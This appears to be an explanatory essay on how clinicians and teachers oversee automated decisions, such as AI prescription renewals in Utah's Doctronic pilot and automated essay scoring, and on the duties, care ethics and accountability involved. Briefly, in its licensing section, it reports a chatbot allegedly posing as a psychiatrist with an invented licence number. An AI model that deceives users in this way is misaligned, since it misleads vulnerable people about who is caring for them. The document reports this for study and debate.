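# Human mediation of automated decisions in health care and education: professional duties and user preferences

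## How a person can stand between a system and a patient or student

Hospitals, clinics, schools and exam boards now use software for tasks that people used to do, such as answering a patient's message, renewing a prescription, marking an essay or coaching a pupil through an equation. In most of these uses, a clinician or teacher still stands between the software and the person it affects. Any such arrangement is called *human mediation*. These arrangements differ considerably in what the professional sees and whether they see it in time for anything to change.

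### What the systems do

Much of American doctors' use of AI is for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of doctors reported using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, 19% for drafting replies to patients' messages (up from 9% in 2024) and 17% as an aid to diagnosis. These figures are rough because the doctors volunteered and reported their own use. In February 2026, Epic, a large maker of electronic health records, released a tool that uses the conversation during a visit to draft the note and prepare orders, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's AI scribe goes live*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers at a New York health system used only about a fifth of the AI-drafted replies to patients in 2023 and 2024.

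Other systems work closer to the patient. Snider (2026), a nurse at Emory Healthcare, describes software that sorts incoming messages and routes them to a team, a simple form of triage. Sutter Health has put a chatbot in the portal where patients read their records (HIT Consultant, 2026). In Utah, Doctronic is piloting software that renews prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

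In education, automated marking has the longest history. Texas has used a scoring engine for written answers in its state tests since December 2023. Newer systems use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, to comment on drafts or tutor students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a mid-2025 trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. For some pupils, a Google model drafted the tutor's messages in a maths chat and a human tutor checked each one. Colleges and school districts also run programs that use attendance and grades to estimate which students may drop out, usually so that an adviser can contact them.

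The professional's position matters more for a prescription refill or a mark than for a draft reply, which has no effect until somebody sends it. A refill or a mark can be an *automated decision*, meaning a decision about a person that software makes or largely settles.

### Five arrangements

In *human contact*, a clinician or teacher deals with the patient or student directly, whatever software runs in the background. In *prior review*, a professional reads and approves each of the system's outputs before it takes effect or reaches the patient or student. In *later review*, a professional checks all the outputs, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. With a *human on request*, the system acts alone, but the patient or student can ask for a person. With *no human*, nobody checks the outputs and the patient or student cannot ask for a person.

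Engineers and lawyers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by their causal role. The process produces no output without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop stands outside its normal operation but can prevent, change or override the result. Prior review puts a person in the loop, and later review is a delayed version of being on the loop. The phrase "on the loop" is too broad for present purposes because it covers both a nurse who can halt a refill in progress and a doctor who reads about it three weeks later.

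Many systems also hand cases they can't settle to a person. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic's software defers to a clinician when it detects something unusual. This mixes some of the five arrangements, since a person handles those cases and the rest get whatever check the operator has set up. But the software picks which cases the professional sees, and any error it doesn't flag goes straight through.

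### A prescription refill

Suppose a woman of sixty has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years and has a week's supply left. A refill system confirms her identity, retrieves her pharmacy fill record, asks her about side effects and other drugs, and proposes another 90-day supply. It has no record of a hospital blood test last month that showed her kidneys are working less well, a result nobody has explained to her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that kidney function affects the use of some blood-pressure drugs, and that a full health record may contain such a test but a pharmacy fill record does not reliably include it.

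Under human contact, the patient talks to a doctor or nurse, who must approve anything sent to the pharmacy. The clinician can open her full record, find the test, ask how she has been feeling, and then refuse the refill, change the dose or order more blood work.

Under prior review, the clinician sees the proposal and the information the system gathered, and can stop the refill before it is sent. Whether they find the blood test depends on whether they open the patient's record or approve the refill from the on-screen summary.

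If the review happens later, the patient already has the tablets and may have taken them for weeks. The reviewer can phone her, cancel the rest of the prescription and get the rule changed for the next patient. A reviewer who checks only a sample of cases may never see hers.

When a human is available on request, the safeguard depends on the patient, who has the least information. She can stop the process by asking for a doctor, but she has little reason to, because she feels fine and doesn't know that the test is relevant to her tablets.

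If no human is involved, the only checks are the system's own. In practice, a pharmacist is usually still involved. In the Utah pilot, pharmacists can see that AI generated the renewal and can pass it to a doctor, according to Healthesystems. However, the pharmacist may have only the fill record to judge by.

Automated renewal should be compared with ordinary refill practice, in which a doctor may not consider each request closely. The Utah office notes that clinics often run renewals through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited attention to recent tests, although precise national figures on the depth of review are lacking. AAACN, a US nursing association, describes a refill centre where pharmacy technicians approve or deny requests under a written protocol. In AHRQ's *Scenario*, a federal health agency's chart of refill work before electronic prescribing, office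 staff renew prescriptions by protocol and then inform the doctor. This is later review, with a clerk in place of the software. Still, the Utah office concedes that a conversation at the counter, or a pharmacist's memory of the customer, can make up for missing data in a way that texting with a program does not.

### An essay mark

Suppose a sixteen-year-old writes an exam essay that makes a good argument in an unusual order. A scoring engine trained on essays that people have marked gives it 2 out of 5, though an experienced marker would give it 4.

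With human contact, the teacher reads the essay, decides the mark and discusses it with the student. The teacher may have glanced at the automated score, but also knows the student's other work and can hear an objection immediately.

Under prior review, an examiner reads the essay and the engine's mark before anyone releases a result, and can change the mark, for example from 2 to 4. JCQ, the UK exam boards' joint body, requires teachers who mark coursework with AI tools to review all the work in full and determine the mark themselves, regardless of the tool's result (*AI Use in Assessments*, 2025). Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, points out that full review saves no effort and that seeing the engine's mark may pull the reviewer's own judgement towards it. One remedy is for the examiner to mark the essay separately,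 with a second look if the two marks differ.

When review comes later, the student already has the result. Examiners who happen to check the essay can raise the mark, but a college may already have turned the student down. Williamson asks whether people who check only a sample of essays must re-mark all of them if they find a bad mark they cannot explain.

When a person reviews an automated mark only on request, someone must first suspect that the mark is wrong. In Texas, a parent can take a concern to the school district, which can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The San Antonio Report found that the state charged $50 for this and waived the fee if the score changed. When Dallas's school district sent in thousands of tests, about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. That share is not the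 scoring engine's error rate, because the district chose to request those rescores and human markers also disagree with one another, but it does suggest that the right to ask has some value for those who use it.

If no human is involved, the AI's mark of 2 stands. That would break the rules in England, where Ofqual (2026) does not accept AI as the sole means of awarding marks.

Within one system, human involvement can vary from student to student. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes an engine that first scores every written answer in the English-language tests. At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, as do those the engine flags as odd or doubtful. If a person scores an answer, that score stands. The other students receive the engine's score and have the right to ask for a rescore. People score every answer in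 the Spanish-language tests. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that the minimum of a quarter still applied in September 2026.

### Where the duties come from

Licensing law reserves certain acts, such as diagnosing and prescribing, to licence holders, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is harmed. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist with an invented licence number. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) stresses that the state need not prove an injury and that no court has yet ruled on the claim. Teaching licences mostly govern who may hold a post and seldom reserve acts such as commenting on an essay. Exam rules can reserve such acts to people instead. Ofqual,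 for example, defines an assessor as a person, as Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*.

Negligence law usually applies after harm has occurred. The injured person must show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused the injury. The *standard of care* is what a reasonably competent professional would do in the circumstances. For the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, a court would ask whether such a clinician would have looked for the blood test before renewing. Other clinics' practice counts as evidence, so the hurried refill queue matters legally as well as practically, but a court may still find a common habit careless. Students rarely bring such claims over a mark; their ordinary remedy is an appeal.

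In Europe, data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal information and the decisions that software makes from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts human intervention under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation among the safeguards that depend on a person.

Professional codes require members of a profession to keep confidences, work within their competence, and be honest about mistakes, whether or not a statute mentions these duties. A professional body can discipline a member for a breach even if no patient or student sues.

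As an employer, a hospital or school is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work. It also has duties of its own, such as choosing sound tools, training staff to use them and giving staff time to check. EU law calls an organisation that uses an AI system a *deployer*, to distinguish it from the one that makes the system. JCQ likewise makes the head of a school or college responsible for having arrangements that keep marking within the exam boards' instructions.

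### Deciding, speaking and answering

When a clinic assures patients that "a doctor is involved", it may mean that the doctor decides what happens, speaks to the patient, or is accountable if the result is wrong.

Whether a person makes the decision and whether a person deals with the patient or student are separate questions, and their answers often differ, with or without AI. In a public exam, a stranger marks the essay and never meets the student. A chatbot could also tell a patient what a doctor had decided. In the UK tutoring trial, the model wrote most of the words and the tutors approved 74.4% of its messages without edits, but the LearnLM Team gave the tutors ultimate responsibility for every message. Whether approving an unedited message counts as a decision depends on how carefully the tutor read it.

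A person can therefore be held responsible for a decision they had little part in. Prescriptions in the first phase of the Utah pilot carry a Doctronic physician's name, according to Drug Topics (2026), although the software did the groundwork. Manatt Health describes a bill that would make it harder for AI developers and deployers to escape responsibility, by stopping them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the output broke the causal chain between them and the injury. A patient who asks for "a human" may want someone to weigh her case, to talk to, or to hold to account. Prior review can give her a person who weighs her case and is accountable for it, even if she never speaks to one.

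### Four views

Some hold that a professional must deal with the patient or student directly, because that contact is part of care and teaching. Others would let software prepare the work as long as a professional approves each decision. Their position is close to the American Medical Association's warning, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Still others would let a system act without a professional in each case if it has done well enough in tests and someone monitors its performance. Some would let the patient or student choose a person, the software or a mixture of the two.

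## The view that a professional must conduct the contact or approve the decision

People who want a professional between the software and the patient or student disagree about the professional's role. Some think the professional should provide human contact, so a correct answer from software still leaves part of the duty undone. Others think the professional should judge each case, and that reviewing the software's decision before it takes effect is enough.

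### Dependence and the duty to care

Tamar Tavory, a doctoral candidate in law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and her co-author Pelled base a legal argument on how illness affects people. Their article, *The Duty to Care*, is forthcoming in the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics*, and Pelled summarises it in the university's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*. They argue that most AI rules are written for a patient who can look after her own rights. The rules give her notice, protect her privacy, forbid discrimination, keep a human in the process and offer a remedy after harm. They consider all of these protections necessary, but note that patients are often anxious, confused or impaired, and depend on someone else's judgement about what matters.

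Notice and consent may not be enough, as the example of the woman with the blood-pressure tablets shows. She could read a clear notice that software handles her refill, agree to it, and still not know to ask about a kidney test. Her consent would shift some of the risk to her without helping her manage it. Pelled fears that AI will turn informed consent into "a better interface for transferring responsibility to the patient".

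The argument matters most for software that talks to patients. Such software reassures frightened people, explains discharge instructions and asks about symptoms, and its answers can determine whether someone seeks human help at all. Tavory and Pelled want accountable human support, a reliable route to a person when the patient is worried, and clarity about who is responsible for bad advice, but they don't demand a clinician in every exchange. A well-run system with a human available on request could provide much of this, so the argument needs a further premise to establish a duty of human contact.

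The ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that emerged in the 1980s, begins with relationships and dependence, whereas most rights-based theories begin with separate individuals. Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, applies it to a WhatsApp message in which a mental health support bot told a user who had been confiding in it that its free service was about to end and that support would continue only in a paid version. Professional duties limit how a therapist may end a relationship with a patient, but the company had no such duties. Tavory would give developers duties like a therapist's, including attention to what users need and responsibility for them for as long as they use the product. She wants these duties to supplement the usual rules on privacy, fairness and safety.

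In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) argues that care requires responding to needs as they change, attending to the patient as a particular person, and being accountable for how one interprets those needs. He imagines a patient who has just left hospital and receives automated check-ins about pain, fever and medication. The system might detect a warning sign, but it relies on scripted thresholds. A nurse could also notice what the patient leaves unsaid, and would have to answer for a misreading. Wagner mostly accepts software that helps a clinician who stays responsible. He objects to software that replaces the clinician's contact with the patient, partly because he expects hospitals to lower their idea of care to what the software can do.

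Requiring contact with a professional can be seen as paternalistic. Wagner acknowledges that disability-rights writers have long associated "care" with a loss of control for the people who receive it, but replies that good care follows the person's own needs, preferences and voice. That seems right, but it weakens the case for requiring contact for everyone, because a patient who would rather renew her prescription by text has also expressed a preference.

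### Teaching as a relation

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, gave the ethics of care its best-known application to schools. *The caring relation in teaching* (Noddings, 2012) describes how a caring encounter works. The teacher first pays attention to what the student is going through, including needs the curriculum doesn't anticipate. Her motivation then begins to shift towards the student's needs, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. She responds, and if she can't give the student what he wants, she does so in a way that keeps the conversation open. Finally, the student shows that he has received the care, perhaps by asking another question or returning to his work with more energy. Noddings holds that without this response there is no caring relation, however hard the teacher tried.

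In *Caring in education*, Noddings argues that many conscientious teachers work hard towards goals they have chosen for their students without the students recognising that anyone cares about them. She cites studies of schools where teachers worked hard and students still complained that nobody cared. She considers caring relations the foundation of teaching, partly because students are more likely to accept what a trusted teacher tries to teach, and partly because a teacher who listens finds out what to teach next. She says a teacher must also know the subject.

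Noddings thinks that when a student hates school, and mathematics most of all, the teacher should put the lesson aside for a while and talk with him about other things. A tutoring program could perhaps detect his frustration and offer an easier equation, but nobody would have taken on his trouble as their own. Noddings was writing before today's chatbots. Her account implies that a student needs some adult at school who knows him, but not that every explanation or mark must come from a person.

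Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026) describes an English teacher who applies a similar idea. The teacher uses ChatGPT to make images and find vocabulary, but has promised students never to use AI to evaluate their writing. The teacher believes that students work harder for a human reader, and that 20 years of reading their essays has been the best training in how they think. This fits Noddings's point that the teacher learns from the student's response. With automated marking, the teacher would lose that training even if the marks were accurate. However, this is one teacher's impression, and a good summary of a class's mistakes might recover part of what the teacher would have learned.

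### Whether empathy requires someone who can be affected

Some philosophers think that software can never provide clinical empathy, however good it becomes. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, distinguish between recognising what another person feels, being moved by it, and wanting to help. They accept that AI may become good at recognition, but they define clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response. In their view, software can classify a patient's expressions and infer a suitable reply, but it isn't moved by bad news and has no intention of its own to help.

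From this they conclude that AI cannot have empathy, and that imitating empathy is wrong because the patient responds as if someone were worried about her when nobody is. They also consider whether an imitation might be good enough. If a person with dementia believes the machine cares, they argue, any benefit rests on deception. A competent patient who knows what she is using may benefit from it, as she might from a smart journal, but they would not call this empathy. They suspect that health systems under pressure to pay for fewer human hours would use the word "empathy" to lower patients' expectations.

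One weakness in the argument is that the benefits Montemayor and colleagues cite, such as patients telling doctors more and keeping to treatment, depend on the patient's sense that someone is paying attention. They also say that the person who empathises needs no special conscious feeling. If the benefits come from the patient's perception, experiments are needed to show whether software can produce that perception, and a definition of empathy cannot rule it out. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that health care usually requires only an understanding of the patient's feelings and the ability to communicate it, which AI could plausibly manage. *In praise of empathic AI* adds that people get tired of empathising and tend to avoid it with strangers, whereas AI expresses empathy reliably. The paper also warns that unconditional support from AI could make people self-centred.

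The point about honesty is harder to dismiss. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* observes that a reply saying the software shares a feeling is untrue, however well it reads. How much that matters depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes practical assistance from mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where many think patients must feel that the concern is genuine. High blood pressure is a chronic illness, so the woman in the refill example may well need a clinician she trusts over the years, but that doesn't require a conversation about every refill.

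### A comment the teacher had not read

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), who teaches engineering in the United States, recalls coming back from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 unmarked assignments. He would normally have given such a pile only credit or no credit, so a student who had practised the wrong method would never have found out. He built a tool that marked the work against his instructions and a rubric, a list of marking criteria. The tool could also return the mark and a comment to the student before Swanson had looked at either, so both the judgement and the contact with the student could take place without his review.

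Then a student, happy about an encouraging comment that had prompted him to redo an assignment, came to Swanson. Nothing in the comment was wrong, but Swanson had neither written nor seen it. In April 2026 he stopped the tool from sending marks and comments to students automatically. It now drafts them for him to check, edit or reject first.

The student felt encouraged and went back to his work, as in the caring relation that Noddings describes, but his teacher had not paid him any attention. The student wrongly believed that his teacher had written the comment and judged his work. A label saying that AI wrote the comment would have corrected the first belief, but the teacher still would not have judged the work. Swanson minds more about the missing judgement. He says it would have been different if he had read and confirmed the comment, even without changing a word. That would be enough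 for people who want prior review, but someone who believes in human contact might still ask how much contact a student has with a teacher through comments that software drafted.

### A licensed person's judgement in each case

The argument for prior review starts from the idea that a professional's duty is personal. A patient relies on someone who has trained, holds a licence and can lose it. A doctor must meet the standard of care whatever the software recommends. But professionals do delegate tasks, sometimes including the approval of a refill, as at the refill centre staffed by pharmacy technicians. So the duty being personal can't by itself explain why a technician may follow a written protocol and software may not. A defender would have to add that the technician can notice something odd and is a person the clinic can hold to account.

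Noticing something odd matters because judgement has to fit the individual. A scoring engine or refill system works from patterns in many cases, and a particular case may depend on a fact the system doesn't have. Swanson's tool has sometimes taken points off because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page or the writing was too faint, and he gave the points back after looking at the work. In medicine, the right choice also depends on what the patient values, such as which side effects she will accept.

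A professional can approve a decision without judging the individual. Wagner describes a patient who first answers a triage chatbot's questions. The chatbot produces a risk score and a list of likely conditions, and a hurried clinician starts from that summary and confirms the checklist when they should be asking the patient what happened. Swanson similarly argues that reviewing a mark means checking the student's work against the rubric and taking ownership of the result, so glancing at the score and clicking "approve" does not count.

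The professional must also be able to give reasons. A student who gets 2 out of 5 should be able to ask why and dispute the answer, and Swanson thinks a teacher can't just cite the system in reply. Language models can write fluent explanations on request, but these can sound convincing without reflecting what produced the mark. A teacher who has read the essay can defend the mark or change it. Swanson also noticed that students who would never tell him he was wrong will happily say that the AI was wrong. The software may therefore make it easier for students to ask for reasons, if a person listens to the complaint.

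Finally, someone must be answerable for the decision. Wagner uses "accountability" to mean having to justify a decision and face the consequences, and he thinks this requires an agent who can recognise a criticism and respond to it. If software acts alone and a patient is injured, she can't question anyone who considered her case, though she may still have a remedy, since a company can pay compensation and a regulator can withdraw a product.

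Better software would weaken some of these claims more than others. A refill system with access to the full record might find the kidney test more reliably than a tired doctor, and a future scoring engine might explain its marks faithfully, but neither would have a professional licence that could be taken away. Anyone who favours prior review because people are more accurate should be prepared to change their mind if the evidence changes. That evidence would not give the same reason to someone who favours review because a person must answer for the decision, but they must accept that this person will sometimes be less accurate than the machine.

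### What professional bodies and unions ask for

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. The policies cover clinical decision support and insurers' coverage decisions. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that they also call for transparency and audits. "Oversight" is a looser term than "approval", since it could describe a doctor who checks a sample of last month's refills. But the AMA's warning that prescription renewals are not routine checkboxes suggests that it wants a doctor to consider each one.

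The American Medical Association (AMA) also values contact. Its new framework for the physician's role lists five lasting responsibilities, with trust through human connection first and clinical judgement second. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also values both contact and professional judgement. According to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), the college calls the relationship between patient and physician the core of health care, asks doctors to recommit to the skills of caring, and says that AI should promote a physician's independent judgement and not replace it. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) notes that the college also opposed replacing physicians' judgement with AI in 2024.

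Nurses have focused on their power to disagree with the software. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes two bills that its California affiliate sponsored and the state legislature passed in 2026. AB 1979 would stop health care organisations from using AI to replace a licensed professional's clinical judgement. AB 2575 would affirm health workers' right to override unsafe outputs without retaliation from their employer. Unlike doctors' groups, which mostly discuss what physicians must keep doing, the nurses' union focuses on what employers must not do to nurses. This may be because nurses have less say over which systems they use.

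In education, the Modern Language Association, a scholarly body for language and literature, comes close to the view that a professional must conduct the contact. In a statement that Edutopia quotes, it describes communication, education and assessment as "human-centered activities, conducted for human-centered purposes". New York City's guidance for its public schools is nearer to the view that a professional must approve the decision. Swanson reports that under this guidance AI must not replace educators' decision-making, which would still allow a teacher to use a mark drafted by AI.

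### Professional self-interest

Rules that require a professional also guarantee work for professionals. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised AB 2575 for ensuring that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". Patients who have to pay for an appointment to renew a prescription for a familiar medicine may question whether the rule protects them or the professionals.

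Having a motive for a view doesn't make the view wrong, and its opponents have motives too. National Nurses United says that hospital corporations, health plans and technology groups lobbied against the California bills. Some defenders of the human role also bear its burdens themselves. The English teacher in Edutopia can spend weeks on comments for almost 200 students, and Swanson gave up the most automated feature of his own tool. The duties Tavory proposes would fall on developers and would not create jobs for therapists.

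A profession's self-interest is a reason for caution about its factual claims. When the president of the nurses' union says that nurses catch errors every day, she is well placed to know but also has a reason to exaggerate, so independent studies of human review should carry more weight. It also helps to assess each demand separately. A nurse's right to override a dangerous output protects patients even in a hospital that is cutting staff. It is less clear how patients benefit from a rule that only a doctor may approve a routine refill, and clearer how doctors do, so that rule needs better evidence.

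### Too few professionals

Requiring a professional to conduct the contact does little for someone who can't get an appointment. Tavory herself begins with the shortage of mental health staff and notes that bots offer cheap support at any hour. In Swanson's classroom, the realistic alternative to an AI comment was often no comment. Even a one-minute check of each of those 450 assignments would have taken him seven and a half hours.

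Noddings would say that a school in which teachers can't form relations with students should change its conditions. She suggests smaller classes, less pressure from standardised tests, and keeping teachers and students together for about three years. These are sensible aims, but they won't come soon enough to help a student who is waiting for an essay to be marked.

Wagner considers the argument that a simulation is better than nothing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital staff placed latex gloves filled with warm water in the hands of isolated patients to imitate touch. The study he cites reported higher oxygen levels and lower blood pressure afterwards, though it didn't compare the glove with a human hand. Wagner accepts that the glove helped but doesn't consider it care, and an isolated patient might agree with him and still want it.

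The stronger reply concerns what happens after the emergency. In *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, Kimani (2026) asks what people give up when staff shortages make robotic care look necessary. She imagines a person with dementia who calms down when a robot detects distress and plays soothing sounds. Because the calm looks like evidence of good care, nobody sees that a caregiver's work has disappeared while the patient's need remains. The Council of Europe observes that vulnerability and dependency in illness do not change as quickly as technology does.

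Software could also relieve the shortage by giving professionals more time for contact. Swanson hopes to spend the hours he saves on better lessons and feedback. He can choose how to use that time, but a hospital or school could use the same saving to employ fewer people, as Montemayor and colleagues fear. The shortage is a good reason to use software where contact matters least and to keep professionals for people who are frightened, impaired or newly ill. It doesn't make software equivalent to a professional, and an organisation that uses the shortage to justify software should be able to show how it used the saved hours.

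### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, raises a different problem with holding a human answerable. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The person protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Kimani draws on a study by Elish and Hwang of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, which found that the nearest human was still held accountable even though people and machines had come to share control. Kimani expects the same in health care, where a clinician may take the blame for failures that began with a system's design or a manager's decision to use it.

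This is a serious objection to prior review, because an approval attaches the approver's name to the decision. Suppose a covering clinician approves the blood-pressure refill from a summary that leaves out the kidney test, and the patient comes to harm. The record will show who approved the refill, but it may not show who decided to rely on pharmacy data or who gave the clinician a queue that left a few seconds for each patient. Pelled shares this concern and asks whether the physician is really supervising the output or merely lending legitimacy to an automated process.

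AB 2575 would give health workers a right to override the tool and would prevent developers and deployers from defending themselves by blaming the worker who used it. It would then be harder to make a nurse bear the whole loss. But the bill wouldn't give her more time or let her see the missing test, and a right to override is of little use if she has no way to tell that the output is wrong.

Removing the human wouldn't automatically put the blame in the right place either. The injured patient would have to pursue a company or a hospital, and might find it harder to learn who had decided what. It would be better to match responsibility to control. Swanson can fairly answer for his marks because he built the tool, sets the assignments, sees the original work and can change any result. Few clinicians or teachers have that much control over the software their employers buy. A hospital that wants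 a clinician to answer for each refill would need to provide the full record, enough time to read it and freedom to refuse, and it would have to accept responsibility itself for choosing the system. Reviewing each refill this way before it is issued takes far longer than signing it, and clinicians are already short of time.

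## The view that tested systems may act without a professional in each case

Some people conclude that checking every prescription refill should stop, because clinics don't have time to do it carefully. Once a system has done well in tests, they would mostly accept later review of a sample of its decisions, with a human available on request.

### People who get no help in time

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. In it, the institute argues that long waits and staff shortages already hurt people, so a state that delays a solution is choosing to let the harm continue. It expects patients to use AI for medical questions whatever the law says, and would prefer that they do so inside a supervised system.

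Doctronic reported such shortages in Utah in its application, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which states that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and research linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including the price of the drug.

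Supporters add that routine tasks are easy to test. Refilling a familiar tablet involves much the same questions each time, so doctors can compare the software's answers with their own over hundreds of cases. Utah law already lets pharmacists dispense emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Supporters also think a company or hospital can take responsibility for the results, because it can insure itself, compensate a patient and correct a fault for all later patients.

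### An eye exam that no eye doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. LumineticsCore, made by the American company Digital Diagnostics, does one such exam without an eye doctor. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether they show more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others repeat the exam in a year.

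The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had compared its results with expert readings of more detailed images from 819 adults. The system detected the disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, beating the targets the researchers had set in advance. It missed about one case in eight, which has to be weighed against the cases that go undetected because the patient never has an exam.

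In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an automated eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist, with an explanation of why the exam mattered. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal automated result, 64% then saw a specialist.

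This is strong evidence about exam completion, but not about preventing vision loss. Part of the gain probably came from having the camera in the clinic, and a remote eye doctor could read the same photographs. But the clinic would have to pay for each reading, and the family might have gone home before the result arrived. The patients also still had human contact, because they were there to see their diabetes team.

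### Schools where software teaches

Alpha School, a network of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, similarly divides the work between software and adults. Pupils spend about two hours a day on core subjects, using software that adjusts to their progress. Adults called guides motivate and coach them but don't teach the lessons, and the rest of the day goes to projects and practical skills. The arrangement could meet Noddings's demand for an adult who knows the student, if the guides spend their time getting to know their pupils.

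The evidence that pupils learn well comes mainly from Alpha itself. The school says they progress at least twice as fast as their peers, based on MAP, an outside organisation's standardised test. But families who pay around $40,000 a year or more differ from most others, and national test norms don't adjust for that difference. A fair test would compare children who won a place by lottery with children who lost. Alpha's claim isn't based on such a study, and trials of single AI tutoring tools can't replace one. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department refused to license an online public school on the same model, partly because it considered the model untested.

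### Utah's refill pilot

Utah's government has published an unusually full record of trying out this view. The state runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which it suspends certain rules for a named company so it can test a product under supervision. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

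To renew a prescription through the AI system in Utah, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national network of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it can't start or change a treatment. It covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances or injections. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

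The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases. Originally, a Utah-licensed doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after it was sent, and from then on they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave that phase, and the office must approve the move.

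A doctor's name stays on every prescription, even in the later phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the professionals named in these agreements are responsible for what the tool does, and that their licensing standards are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the office's agreement with Doctronic, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor doesn't deal with the patient directly. An injured patient can still sue, but the licensing division has given up part of its power over the doctor, the only person whose name the patient can see.

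### The medical board's call for a halt

In a letter to the state's AI office on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated or weak treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May.

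The state refused the next day. Its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a good answer about phase one, but the board was mainly worried about software authorising refills on its own. Officials could only promise that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the later phases. They invited the board, which has an advisory role, to examine the data and help vet future proposals. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the office.

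Some criticisms led to changes. In May, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, which the state has since done. For certain blood thinners, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

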